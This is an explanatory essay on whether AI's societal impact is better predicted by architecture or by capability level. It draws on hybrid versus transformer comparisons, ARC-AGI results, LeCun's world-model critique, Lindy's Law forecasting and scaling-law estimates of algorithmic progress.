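# Does AI's impact on society depend on its architecture or on its capability level?

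## What is being compared: architecture, capability and impact

People who forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society tend to start either from how the systems are built or from what they can do. Most of today's best-known systems are large language models, and most of those use a network design known as the transformer. People who start from architecture see the strengths and weaknesses of that design as a good guide to which jobs, sciences and crimes AI will change. People who start from capability would say that if a system writes working software for less than a programmer costs, forecasters don't need to know how it works internally. The first group has reason to watch for new network designs, and the second to watch test results. The two approaches also raise the question of how far spending on more computing power can make up for a worse design.

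Two models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, differ in architecture but perform similarly on mathematics and general question answering. The earlier model, Olmo 3 7B, is a transformer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) built a counterpart by replacing three quarters of the attention layers, the transformer's main component, with recurrent layers. Both models have about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learned from about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The finished base models scored 54.6 (transformer) and 55.1 (hybrid) on mathematics, and 72.5 and 72.9 on general question answering, so someone using them for such work would struggle to tell them apart.

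The two models match less closely on other tests. On multiple-choice science questions, the hybrid led by 70.0 to 66.2. On RULER, which tests finding and using facts in long texts, the transformer led by 95.8 to 92.8 at 4,000 tokens, but the hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both models used the same method to extend the length of text they could read. Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean", which seems fair. But the hybrid is slightly larger, and a later stage of its training used bigger batches and slightly different data, so a gap of half a point is not evidence of a difference between the designs.

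Suppose a law firm wants to use one of these models to search long contracts. Knowing that a model is a hybrid is useful if the firm has seen only the mathematics scores, but it is much less clear what this knowledge adds once the firm also has the RULER scores.

### What an architecture is

A neural network is a program made of simple units in layers, where each connection between units has a number called its weight. Training means feeding the network examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The architecture is the plan for which parts connect and how information passes between them. Size, data and training method are separate from architecture, but arguments about "architecture" often mistakenly include them.

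A convolutional network applies one small set of weights to every patch of an image, so when it learns to detect a pattern in one corner, it also detects that pattern in another. The LSTM ("long short-term memory") led language modelling before the transformer. It is a recurrent network, which reads a text one step at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. The transformer, which dates from 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to let every position in a text draw directly on every other, instead of reading the text step by step.

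That directness requires work that grows with the square of the text's length, and the network has to store something for every token it has read. Hybrids use fewer attention layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the chip maker that rely mostly on Mamba-2, a modern recurrent layer whose memory stays the same size however long the text grows. They keep a few attention layers to pass information between any two points in the text. By Merrill and colleagues' figures, a recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid holds about 1 mebibyte of memory, while one common form of full attention layer would need 128 mebibytes at 32,000 tokens.

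In theory, such differences limit what a network can compute. Take the shell game, in which someone swaps five cups many times and the player must say where the ball is. A transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve this for arbitrarily long series of swaps if it has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. (This result assumes an unproven but widely accepted conjecture in complexity theory.) The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid can solve it, because they update a stored state after each swap. But a purely recurrent network has a fixed amount of memory, so if it reads a long enough list and is then asked for the 36th item, it may no longer have that item stored. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve a task that combines the two problems and that neither a transformer nor a purely recurrent network can solve.

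They also point out that Mamba, though recurrent, shares the transformer's limit on the shell game, so "hybrid" covers designs with different theoretical limits. The proofs concern inputs of unlimited length and don't show how often these limits affect ordinary work.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Merrill and colleagues estimate it with a common rule of thumb, C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For Olmo Hybrid, that gives 6 × 7 billion × 6 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. Post-training is all the training that follows the first, most expensive stage of learning from raw data. It usually includes practice on worked examples and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs to make them more likely.

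### Why "large language model" does not name an architecture

A large language model (LLM) is a large network first trained to predict text. The term doesn't specify an architecture, so Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are both LLMs even though their architectures differ. Hybrids are also built at large scale. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any given token. Merrill and colleagues list Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear among other recent hybrids.

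Text-diffusion models make the term "architecture" harder to apply, because how a model generates text is a separate choice from how its parts connect. An ordinary language model writes one token after another, while a diffusion model starts from masked or noisy text and fills in many positions over several rounds. *Dream 7B* (2025) cites LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters whose performance was competitive with the conventional LLaMA3-8B, and Mercury Coder, a commercial model for writing code. Diffusion is not a rival architecture to the transformer, since it can run on a transformer or on another kind of network. The scaling work that *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reviews includes a comparison of diffusion and ordinary generation on the same Llama-style transformers, and *DiffuMamba* (2025) runs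 diffusion on a recurrent network.

The products people use include much more than an architecture. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how one hybrid model was developed from a text-only base model into a system that works with images, video and software tools. Its reinforcement learning included competitive programming and financial research in company filings. The system also runs inside a harness, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated attempts. Training on software projects made the model worse at handling very long texts, and its score on a million-token version of RULER was 33.5. Training on a further 9 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the whole run, brought the score back to 81.0. These are the company's own figures, but they illustrate how training can change a model's capability while its architecture stays the same.

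This ambiguity affects the claim that LLMs are a dead end. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the news site Transformer, attributes that claim to leading researchers. Some sceptics blame the structure of the networks, while others blame the way the networks learn.

### From architecture to impact, and how to test the links

Architecture, training compute and data produce a model. Post-training and a harness turn the model into a system. The system's capability level is the difficulty of the tasks it completes reliably, at a stated cost and with stated tools. People and firms may then adopt the system. Adoption may change something outside the laboratory, such as output, jobs, revenue, security or opinion, and societal impact is that measured change. Revenue also pays for more compute, which creates a feedback loop.

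Any of these links can be weak. *The myth of the monolith* (Kerry and Mishra, 2025) discusses a McKinsey survey in which the most common business use of AI was support for marketing strategy, ahead of advanced robotics or scientific modelling. A forecaster who knew only what the best systems could do would have had little reason to expect marketing to come first.

Because capability is defined "at a stated cost", a faster system can count as more capable even if it is no more accurate. NVIDIA claims in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) that a hybrid with nine billion parameters equals or beats the similarly sized Qwen3-8B on reasoning tests while producing up to six times as much text in the same time. If capability meant accuracy alone, that speed would be an effect of architecture separate from capability. Under the definition used here, much of it is a difference in capability. A reader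 who favours architecture could reasonably object that this definition reclassifies some of the best evidence for their view. The remedy is to compare systems that are equally accurate separately from systems that also match in price and speed.

The test for choosing between the predictors comes from probability theory. Capability screens off architecture if, once capability is known, architecture adds nothing to the prediction of impact. In symbols:

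P(impact | capability, architecture) = P(impact | capability)

The left side is the probability of some effect given a system's architecture and capability, and the right side is the probability given its capability alone. Architecture can still be an important cause if the equation holds. Tall parents tend to have tall children, but anyone who has already measured a child learns nothing more from the parents' height about whether the child can reach a shelf. Architecture could likewise affect impact only through capability.

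The test allows three answers. Capability alone may predict impact, in which case equally capable systems have the same effects whatever their design. Architecture may also matter, so that knowing the design of equally capable systems helps predict who uses them or what goes wrong. Or both may predict impact poorly because it depends mostly on adoption, in which case the same system would have very different effects in different firms or countries.

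The test assumes that someone knows a system's capability level, but nobody knows this for systems that do not exist yet. Architecture might therefore be useless for predicting the effects of a system already on the market and still help forecasters guess what systems will be able to do in five years.

### How to measure capability

The most basic measure of capability is test loss, which records how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, but it is hard to tell from a precise loss figure how much useful work a model can do. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, such as the mathematics questions on which the two Olmo models came out level. Any one benchmark covers little ground, and good models eventually get nearly everything right, so the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which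 allows comparison of models that never took the same tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. Its 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A score on a practical task also depends on the harness, the software and tools around the model, which is why the definition of capability mentions tools. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA reports that making parallel attempts and having the model verify its own work raised a score on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 62.7% to 71.9%.

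A single capability score can also hide differences between kinds of AI. Kerry and Mishra argue against treating AI as one thing, and point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. Neither fits sensibly on a scale of general ability, yet both could matter a great deal to people who need protein structures or weather forecasts. For systems like these, "capability" has to mean capability at a particular task.

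### Two definitions that leave architecture out

The term "transformative AI" is defined by AI's effects, without reference to its design. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined it "roughly and conceptually" as AI that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* cites Maas, who likewise finds that the term focuses more on societal impact than on the specific architecture.

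The bar for calling AI transformative is very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and found that the industrial revolution changed them more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it is far from obvious what it would mean for an advance in AI to cause change on that scale.

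A definition by effects is also hard to use for forecasting, because nobody can apply it with confidence until the effects have arrived. Karnofsky offers a more detailed definition based largely on capability. A system can qualify by being able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at about the cost of a human worker, or by being able to do all the work of the scientists behind some world-changing technology. He adds that neither definition strictly implies the other. This makes sense, because a system could be able to do most jobs and yet hardly anyone might employ it, at least for a while.

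European law also leaves out architecture, but it starts from capability. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in *General-purpose AI models* by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, covers a model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model may be trained on large amounts of data, but the definition doesn't require it. According to the European Union's *Recital 97*, an explanatory passage in the Act, the definition should rest on "key functional characteristics", so a transformer, a hybrid and a diffusion model could all qualify. Recital 98, which the European Commission quotes in its guidance, uses size as a sign of generality and treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general.

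According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can fall into the stricter "systemic risk" category either because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market for other reasons. Article 51 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the rule of thumb above, Olmo Hybrid used about a fortieth of that. A developer can check a compute threshold before anyone has tested or adopted the model. But the threshold is a good proxy for capability only while a given amount of compute produces roughly the same capability, and a better architecture, among other things, can change how much it produces.

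## The arguments for architecture and for capability

The capability argument is short:

1. Users, employers and attackers respond to what a system does and what it costs.
2. Two systems with equal capability do the same things at the same cost.
3. So two systems with equal capability have equal effects on society, whatever their architecture.

The first premise is mostly right. A company that wants invoices processed compares error rates and prices, and a criminal who wants to break into a network cares only whether the attack works. The exceptions are people who need to know how a system reaches its answers. In a 2026 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi observe that nobody can readily tell which parts of its input an LLM discards, so officials who rely on one cannot easily correct for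 the loss. They leave open whether another architecture that worked as well would be equally hard to understand. If one were easier to understand, a ministry might prefer it, and architecture would then affect who adopts AI.

The second premise needs the broad definition of capability, which includes speed and price as well as accuracy. But if capability included everything that anyone could respond to, the premise would be true by definition and the argument would be trivial. The definition therefore has to exclude some things, such as the cost of building a system, as distinct from the cost of using it. Two systems could cost the same per answer even though only a handful of companies could afford to train one of them. Farrell and Shalizi expect a less centralised economy if small, cheap language models come to do much of the work of large ones. Their point concerns size more than architecture,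 but a design that needed far less compute could have the same effect.

The argument also leaves open when the effects will arrive. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) expect current technology to need another five to ten years to spread, even within business. Their report on a puzzle contest for AI systems, *ARC Prize 2025*, cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that about 7% of ChatGPT's free users had tried its "thinking" mode. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow adoption. Such delays make the timing harder to predict from capability, but no easier to predict from architecture.

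### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for trusting compute over clever design in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers usually work as though their computing power were fixed, so they try to improve programs by building in more human knowledge. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more of it becomes available. Progress on the hand-built methods levels off, and general methods that can use the extra computing power overtake them.

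He gives four cases. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Some twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by the American defence agency DARPA, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, deep networks made earlier methods that looked for edges and "generalized cylinders" obsolete.

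These cases support less than people often take from them. Sutton argues against building in human knowledge of the subject matter, which an architecture need not contain. He grants that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances. Attention and recurrence are similarly general, and "The Bitter Lesson" doesn't rank them. A forecaster who accepted its argument in 2016 could have expected a general learning method to win in language, but could not have known whether it would be the LSTM or something new. Sutton also chose prominent cases to illustrate his point and did not survey all the attempts, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

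The lesson is about which methods produce highly capable systems. Someone could accept it and still believe that two equally capable systems with different designs would affect society differently.

### The ceiling argument

The main argument for looking at how systems are built claims that LLMs have a limit:

1. Human-level intelligence requires some particular ability.
2. LLMs lack that ability because of how they are built, and more compute will not supply it.
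3. The largest effects on society require that ability too.
4. So the design of LLMs limits how far they can change society.

Critics disagree about which ability is missing. Yann LeCun, one of the main inventors of the convolutional network and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it is a world model, a learned ability to predict how the world will respond to actions. According to the Chinese news report *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (凤凰网, 2026), he said in Seoul in October 2026 that any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, while no company has built a car that drives itself everywhere. He accepts that predicting the next word works well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but argues that most of what happens in the physical world is much harder to predict than language.

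The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need help from symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and program code. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that investments of about half a trillion dollars in pure scaling had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work. François Chollet, who designed the puzzles behind the ARC Prize, emphasises the ability to learn a new skill from a few examples.

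LeCun's driving example also counts against systems other than LLMs. The model in Waymo's self-driving cars is not an LLM and learns from driving, yet Transformer reports that it has driven more than 200 million miles. Needing enormous amounts of experience seems to be a weakness of current machine learning in general, so replacing LLMs with another existing kind of system would not obviously fix it. Waymo's cars can drive, however, which shows that a system can learn very inefficiently and still learn the task.

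The third premise is also weak. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes LeCun as saying that LLMs will probably become more useful wherever code generation can help, which he calls "a lot of applications". He denies only that this leads to human-level intelligence. He could be right on both points and LLMs could still change a large part of the economy, because they could become very capable without reaching human level.

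### JEPA, LeCun's alternative

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build world models. He proposes building them with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which he introduced in 2022. While a language model predicts the next word, a JEPA predicts only a compressed description of what comes next, so it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf will move on a tree beside the road.

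Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small JEPA, with LeCun as a co-author. An encoder turns each video frame oₜ into a short list of numbers, zₜ. A predictor takes that list and an action aₜ, such as a movement of a robot arm, and estimates the list for the next frame:

zₜ = enc(oₜ)

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

Training reduces the squared distance between the predicted description of the next frame and the encoder's actual description of it, ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖². If this were the only term, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving every frame the same description, and the model would learn nothing. Maes and colleagues prevent this "collapse" with a second term, which pushes the descriptions to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. To plan, the system simulates sequences of actions in its model and looks for the one whose predicted end state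 is closest to the goal. It carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

The model has only 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Its success rate at pushing a block into position was 18% higher than the most similar earlier method's. It also planned up to 48 times faster than a world model that relies on a large pre-trained vision network. But the tasks, such as moving a cube or finding the way between two rooms, were much simpler than driving.

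A larger version, V-JEPA 2, has done more. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its makers trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. It could then control robot arms without training for the particular task. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the arms picking up and handling objects in new environments, with people supplying the intermediate goals. The small amount of robot data is impressive, although the model had already been trained on far more video than any person could watch.

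Despite its name, JEPA is a training method, and the network it trains can be a transformer. The encoder and the predictor in *LeWorldModel* are both transformers, and the model differs from an LLM in its data and in what it learns to predict. Developers can also combine the two approaches. *ER-JEPA* (2026) builds on LLM-JEPA, which trains a language model to predict both the next word and JEPA-style descriptions. V-JEPA 2's encoder can supply an LLM with information about video. If LeCun is right, the companies that make LLMs could adopt his training method, and their customers might keep calling the products LLMs.

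### What happened on Chollet's puzzles

Chollet's version of the ceiling argument is the easiest to test, because he built a benchmark for it, ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The test-taker has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so preparation shouldn't help much. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle in the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

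For several years the results favoured Chollet. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's GPT models went from 0% on the first version of his benchmark in 2020 to only 5% in 2024. The Decoder reports him saying that even the much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10%, while people score above 95%. But OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 75.7% in December 2024. Chollet called this a "step-function increase" and said that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

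ARC-AGI-2 was harder than ARC-AGI-1, and o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025. Sixteen months later, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 95.0%. The figures between those dates come from Chollet and colleagues.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | 8% |
| November 2025 | NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
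| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a harness from the company Poetiq | 54% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |

These systems were not all tested on the same hidden puzzles, so small differences in their scores mean little. Some of the rise may also come from familiarity with the format. When Chollet and colleagues tested Gemini 3, its reasoning used the benchmark's colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) even though the instructions mentioned neither colours nor ARC. They infer that its training data contained a good deal of ARC material, but they can't say how much this helped.

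The third version of ARC-AGI is a useful check because it replaces the grid puzzles with interactive environments that a system must explore to discover the goal. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with another harness that preserves more of the model's reasoning between steps. Familiarity with the older puzzles cannot easily explain that rise. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the foundation still declines to call Astra AGI.

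The sceptics reply that models still called "LLMs" are now built differently. The models that did badly on ARC were mostly just larger versions of earlier ones. Later models write out a chain of thought and correct themselves as they go, an approach that ARC Prize says every major laboratory has adopted. Chollet and colleagues describe this as an upgrade "comparable to the invention and scaling of transformers". Marcus likewise says that his 2022 essay "Deep learning is hitting a wall" was about pure scaling, not the upper limits of AI.

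Marcus's favourite example is Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* cites a leaked part of its source code that has 3,167 lines and 486 if-then branch points. Marcus concludes that Claude Code is better because it combines a neural network with symbolic rules, not because of scaling. The leak shows that the rules exist, but measuring how much they contribute would require running the same model with and without them. The Poetiq result comes closer to such a test, since the harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle.

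The sceptics have a good case that larger models alone would not have solved the ARC puzzles, given the scores up to GPT-4.5. But limiting the claim to pure scaling gives up the conclusion of the ceiling argument, because a limit on pure scaling restricts AI's impact only if companies rely on it alone, and they didn't. A forecaster who expected little progress from OpenAI because "LLMs cannot abstract" would have been badly wrong. And if every new technique counts as a departure from LLMs, no success by an LLM company could count against the sceptics.

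ARC also provides evidence that design matters for reaching a given capability. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters and revises its draft answer up to 16 times, scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second, where o3 had scored 3.0%. CompressARC, with just 76,000 parameters and no training before it is given a puzzle, solved 20% of the first version's evaluation set, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. These designs achieved one narrow skill with very few parameters, but neither system can do an everyday task such as drafting an email, so the results fall well short of showing that clever design could do the same for general ability.

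Chollet and colleagues think today's reasoning systems can reliably automate a kind of work if the training data cover the subject well and there is a way to check the answers. Competitive programming meets both conditions. This claim about the limits of AI is more useful than their claims about models, because a forecaster can apply it to a profession without knowing anything about transformers. It also gives a much more specific prediction than "LLMs are a dead end".

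### How long a new paradigm would take

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common view that AGI must be far away if it requires a new paradigm. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he asks how large a break the sceptics think is necessary. LeCun expects to keep deep learning but drop LLMs, which suggests an advance about as big as the transformer. Someone who wants a more radical change might ask for one as big as deep learning itself. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, so in 2026 they were 16 and nine years old.

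He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted for T years can expect to last about T more. The formula behind it is easy to derive. Let L be the total length of the era, and assume that today is equally likely to fall anywhere within it. The fraction that has already passed, T/L, is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The era lasts more than t further years only if L is greater than T + t, which is the same as T/L being less than T/(T + t). The probability of that is T/(T + t), so

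P(the era ends within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

With T = 9, the chance reaches 25% after three years (3/12) and 50% after nine (9/18). With T = 16, it reaches 25% after five years and four months, which Alexander rounds to five years, and 50% after 16 years. He concludes that even people who think AGI requires a new paradigm should put a 25% chance on one arriving within three to five years, about as soon as many believers in LLMs expect AGI.

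The arithmetic is correct, but with T = 9 the same formula also gives a 25% chance that the transformer era lasts more than another 27 years, until after 2053. So Alexander has a good answer to someone who is certain that a new paradigm is decades away, but a weak one to the view that a wait that long is quite possible.

The formula also assumes that today is a typical moment in the era and that nobody knows anything else relevant. Someone who applied it in 2018, when the transformer was a year old, would have given the era an even chance of ending by 2019 and an 89% chance of ending by 2026. By Alexander's own dating, the era was still going. One miss does not refute the formula, which is supposed to be right on average over the whole life of an era, but it does show how little information about the subject the formula uses.

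The choice of milestones matters even more. Alexander's list goes straight from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to deep learning 43 years later. It also includes chain of thought in 2024. If Chollet and colleagues are right that chain of thought was as important as the transformer, then T is 2 and the median wait is only two years. The next big advance also may not be the one that AGI needs, or AGI may need several.

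Alexander anticipates two objections. The first is that the easy discoveries are gone. He replies that the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate, which should make up for it. The second is that a new method would need years of development. He replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computers to do this. This reply works best for a method that can use the same chips and data as LLMs. A method that had to learn from robots might be delayed until enough robots were available. The development time also affects whether a new idea could transform AI almost at once, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered likely and the economist Robin Hanson doubted.

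He also argues more broadly that companies have little reason to risk anything else while LLMs keep improving with scale. If progress stalls, he says, they will try the alternatives that researchers already have, and one of them will continue from where LLMs stopped at about the same rate. If he is right, this supports the capability side, because forecasters could extend the current trend without caring which architecture delivers it. But on the first version of ARC-AGI, anyone who extended the trend from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024 would have missed the jump to 75.7% at the end of that year. New methods can change the rate of progress, so a forecaster who ignores them may underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

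### Large models as cultural technologies

LeCun and Alexander both treat the road to AGI as the main issue. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues reject that starting point in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). They argue that large models summarise and rearrange what people have written, drawn and recorded. Writing, print, markets and bureaucracies also gave people new ways to use information held by others, and some transformed society. They therefore see the history of those technologies, rather than speculation about superintelligent agents, as the best guide to the effects of large models. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

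This argument leads to several predictions that do not follow from a score on a capability test. Because the models are most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, they may make culture more uniform. Companies that distribute information will want to buy it cheaply from the people who produce it, as publishers and writers have long found. Power will tend to shift from those whose data the models contain to those who can use the models fully.

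Whether a model is a cultural technology doesn't depend on its architecture either. Farrell and colleagues write that the models' relatively simple algorithms are "not really the key" to their success, which they credit to libraries, the web, human raters and a growing population of users. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid have different architectures, but both would count as cultural technologies because both learned from human text. *LeWorldModel* is built from transformers but learned from video frames and actions, so the term would fit it badly. In the follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi say that every statistical model sacrifices accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones, including kinds of AI that nobody has invented yet. If they are right, changing the architecture would not remove this trade-off.

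On this argument, training data and use may also predict AI's impact. Two systems could write equally good legal advice even if one was trained on lawyers' work and the other mostly by trial and error against an automatic checker. They might have the same effect on clients, but only the first would give lawyers a reason to demand payment for their data.

The 2025 article's weakest claim is that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that scaling will not change this. ARC-AGI-3 tests exploration, goal-setting and planning, and scores on it have risen from under 1% to 62.7%. This suggests that systems developed from LLMs have become much better at some of what agents do. Farrell and colleagues could fairly answer that the improvement took more than scaling, and that a benchmark supplies the environment in which the system pursues its goals. Even so, the analogy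 with a library catalogue becomes less helpful as systems do more on their own.

Farrell and Shalizi's approach is more convincing where institutions are involved. They consider senior Chinese officials who use LLM-written reports to assess their subordinates. The subordinates can tailor the documents that the model reads, just as they have long manipulated official statistics. Whether the reports give senior officials more control will therefore depend partly on details of the technology and partly on who controls the paperwork.

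## Training experiments: what an architecture is worth in computing power

Sutton expects general methods with enough computing power to overtake cleverer designs, while LeCun and Chollet doubt that more computing power can supply a missing ability. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by training two architectures on the same text, measuring how well each predicts unseen text, and calculating how much more compute the worse one needs to catch up. Estimates range from almost no extra compute to more than a thousand times as much, and the largest are extrapolated from very small models.

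### The scaling law and the compute-equivalent gain

Test loss usually falls in a regular way as training compute grows. A common form of the scaling law is

L = E + aC^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The constant a sets the height of the curve, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the avoidable part of the loss, L − E, is a straight line with slope −α.

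Because the exponents are small, progress takes a lot of compute. Halving L − E takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which is about 1,700 times for a transformer with a measured α of 0.093. The same study measured α = 0.067 for an LSTM, which would need about 31,000 times.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, express the advantage of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method reaches some loss with compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C/f(C). The scaling law then gives the gain. Let the old method have constants a₁ and α₁ and the new one a₂ and α₂, and let E be the same for both because they learn from the same text. Equal loss means

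a₁C^(−α₁) = a₂(C/f)^(−α₂)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is a fixed multiple, (a₁/a₂)^(1/α). A developer with the worse architecture can then match the better one by multiplying its compute budget by that number, at any budget size. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a twofold gain equals about six months of growth.

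If the new method has the larger exponent, its advantage grows with scale. For example, if α₁/α₂ is 0.8, the gain grows as C^0.2, or 1.58-fold for every tenfold increase in compute and about 16-fold for a millionfold increase. A design that looked 1.5 times better in a small experiment would then be about 24 times better in a run a million times larger.

Here C is the old method's budget. In some published figures, C is the new method's budget instead, and the gain grows as C^(α₂/α₁ − 1). In the example, the gain then grows 1.78-fold for each tenfold increase in C and 32-fold over six orders of magnitude. The reported gain is larger under this definition, although the two curves are the same.

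### From the LSTM to the transformer

Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models in 2024 and concluded that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to explain this much-cited estimate, because nobody had shown which inventions accounted for the gain.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers replace one component with an older version and see how much worse the model gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran them on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The largest gain came from a change in how and where the network rescales its internal values, which was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much compute. Adjusting the weights with the optimiser AdamW instead of the older stochastic gradient descent was equivalent to 1.67 times as much compute. The figure was 1.44 for a newer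 way of marking the order of words and 1.17 for a newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output. Different schedules for the size of the training steps changed efficiency by less than 5%.

These gains overlap. Multiplying them together with the gain from replacing the LSTM predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 7.9-fold when they compared their complete modern transformer with an LSTM. Reverting four of the transformer's newer components at once increased the computing power needed by a factor of only 1.33, when the separate results had predicted 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Each old part does badly among new parts, so reverting one component at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

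They then added estimates from other research for three things they had not tested: mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token (about 2-fold), better data (3-fold) and better ways of cutting text into tokens (1.6-fold). The total was only 76-fold, which left about 290-fold unexplained.

Their main explanation is that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a line to each family. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer, a ratio of 0.72, so the transformer's compute advantage grows about 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times less to reach 4.4. At 2017 compute levels, the gain was about 77-fold.

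Extending the lines to the budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. This is the product of three parts:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to an early transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing of model size and data ("Chinchilla") | 3.7× |
| Improvements whose value does not depend on scale | 2.6× |

Gundlach and colleagues compare the gains by their logarithms because the gains multiply. On that measure, the first change accounts for 72% of the total, and the first two together account for 88%.

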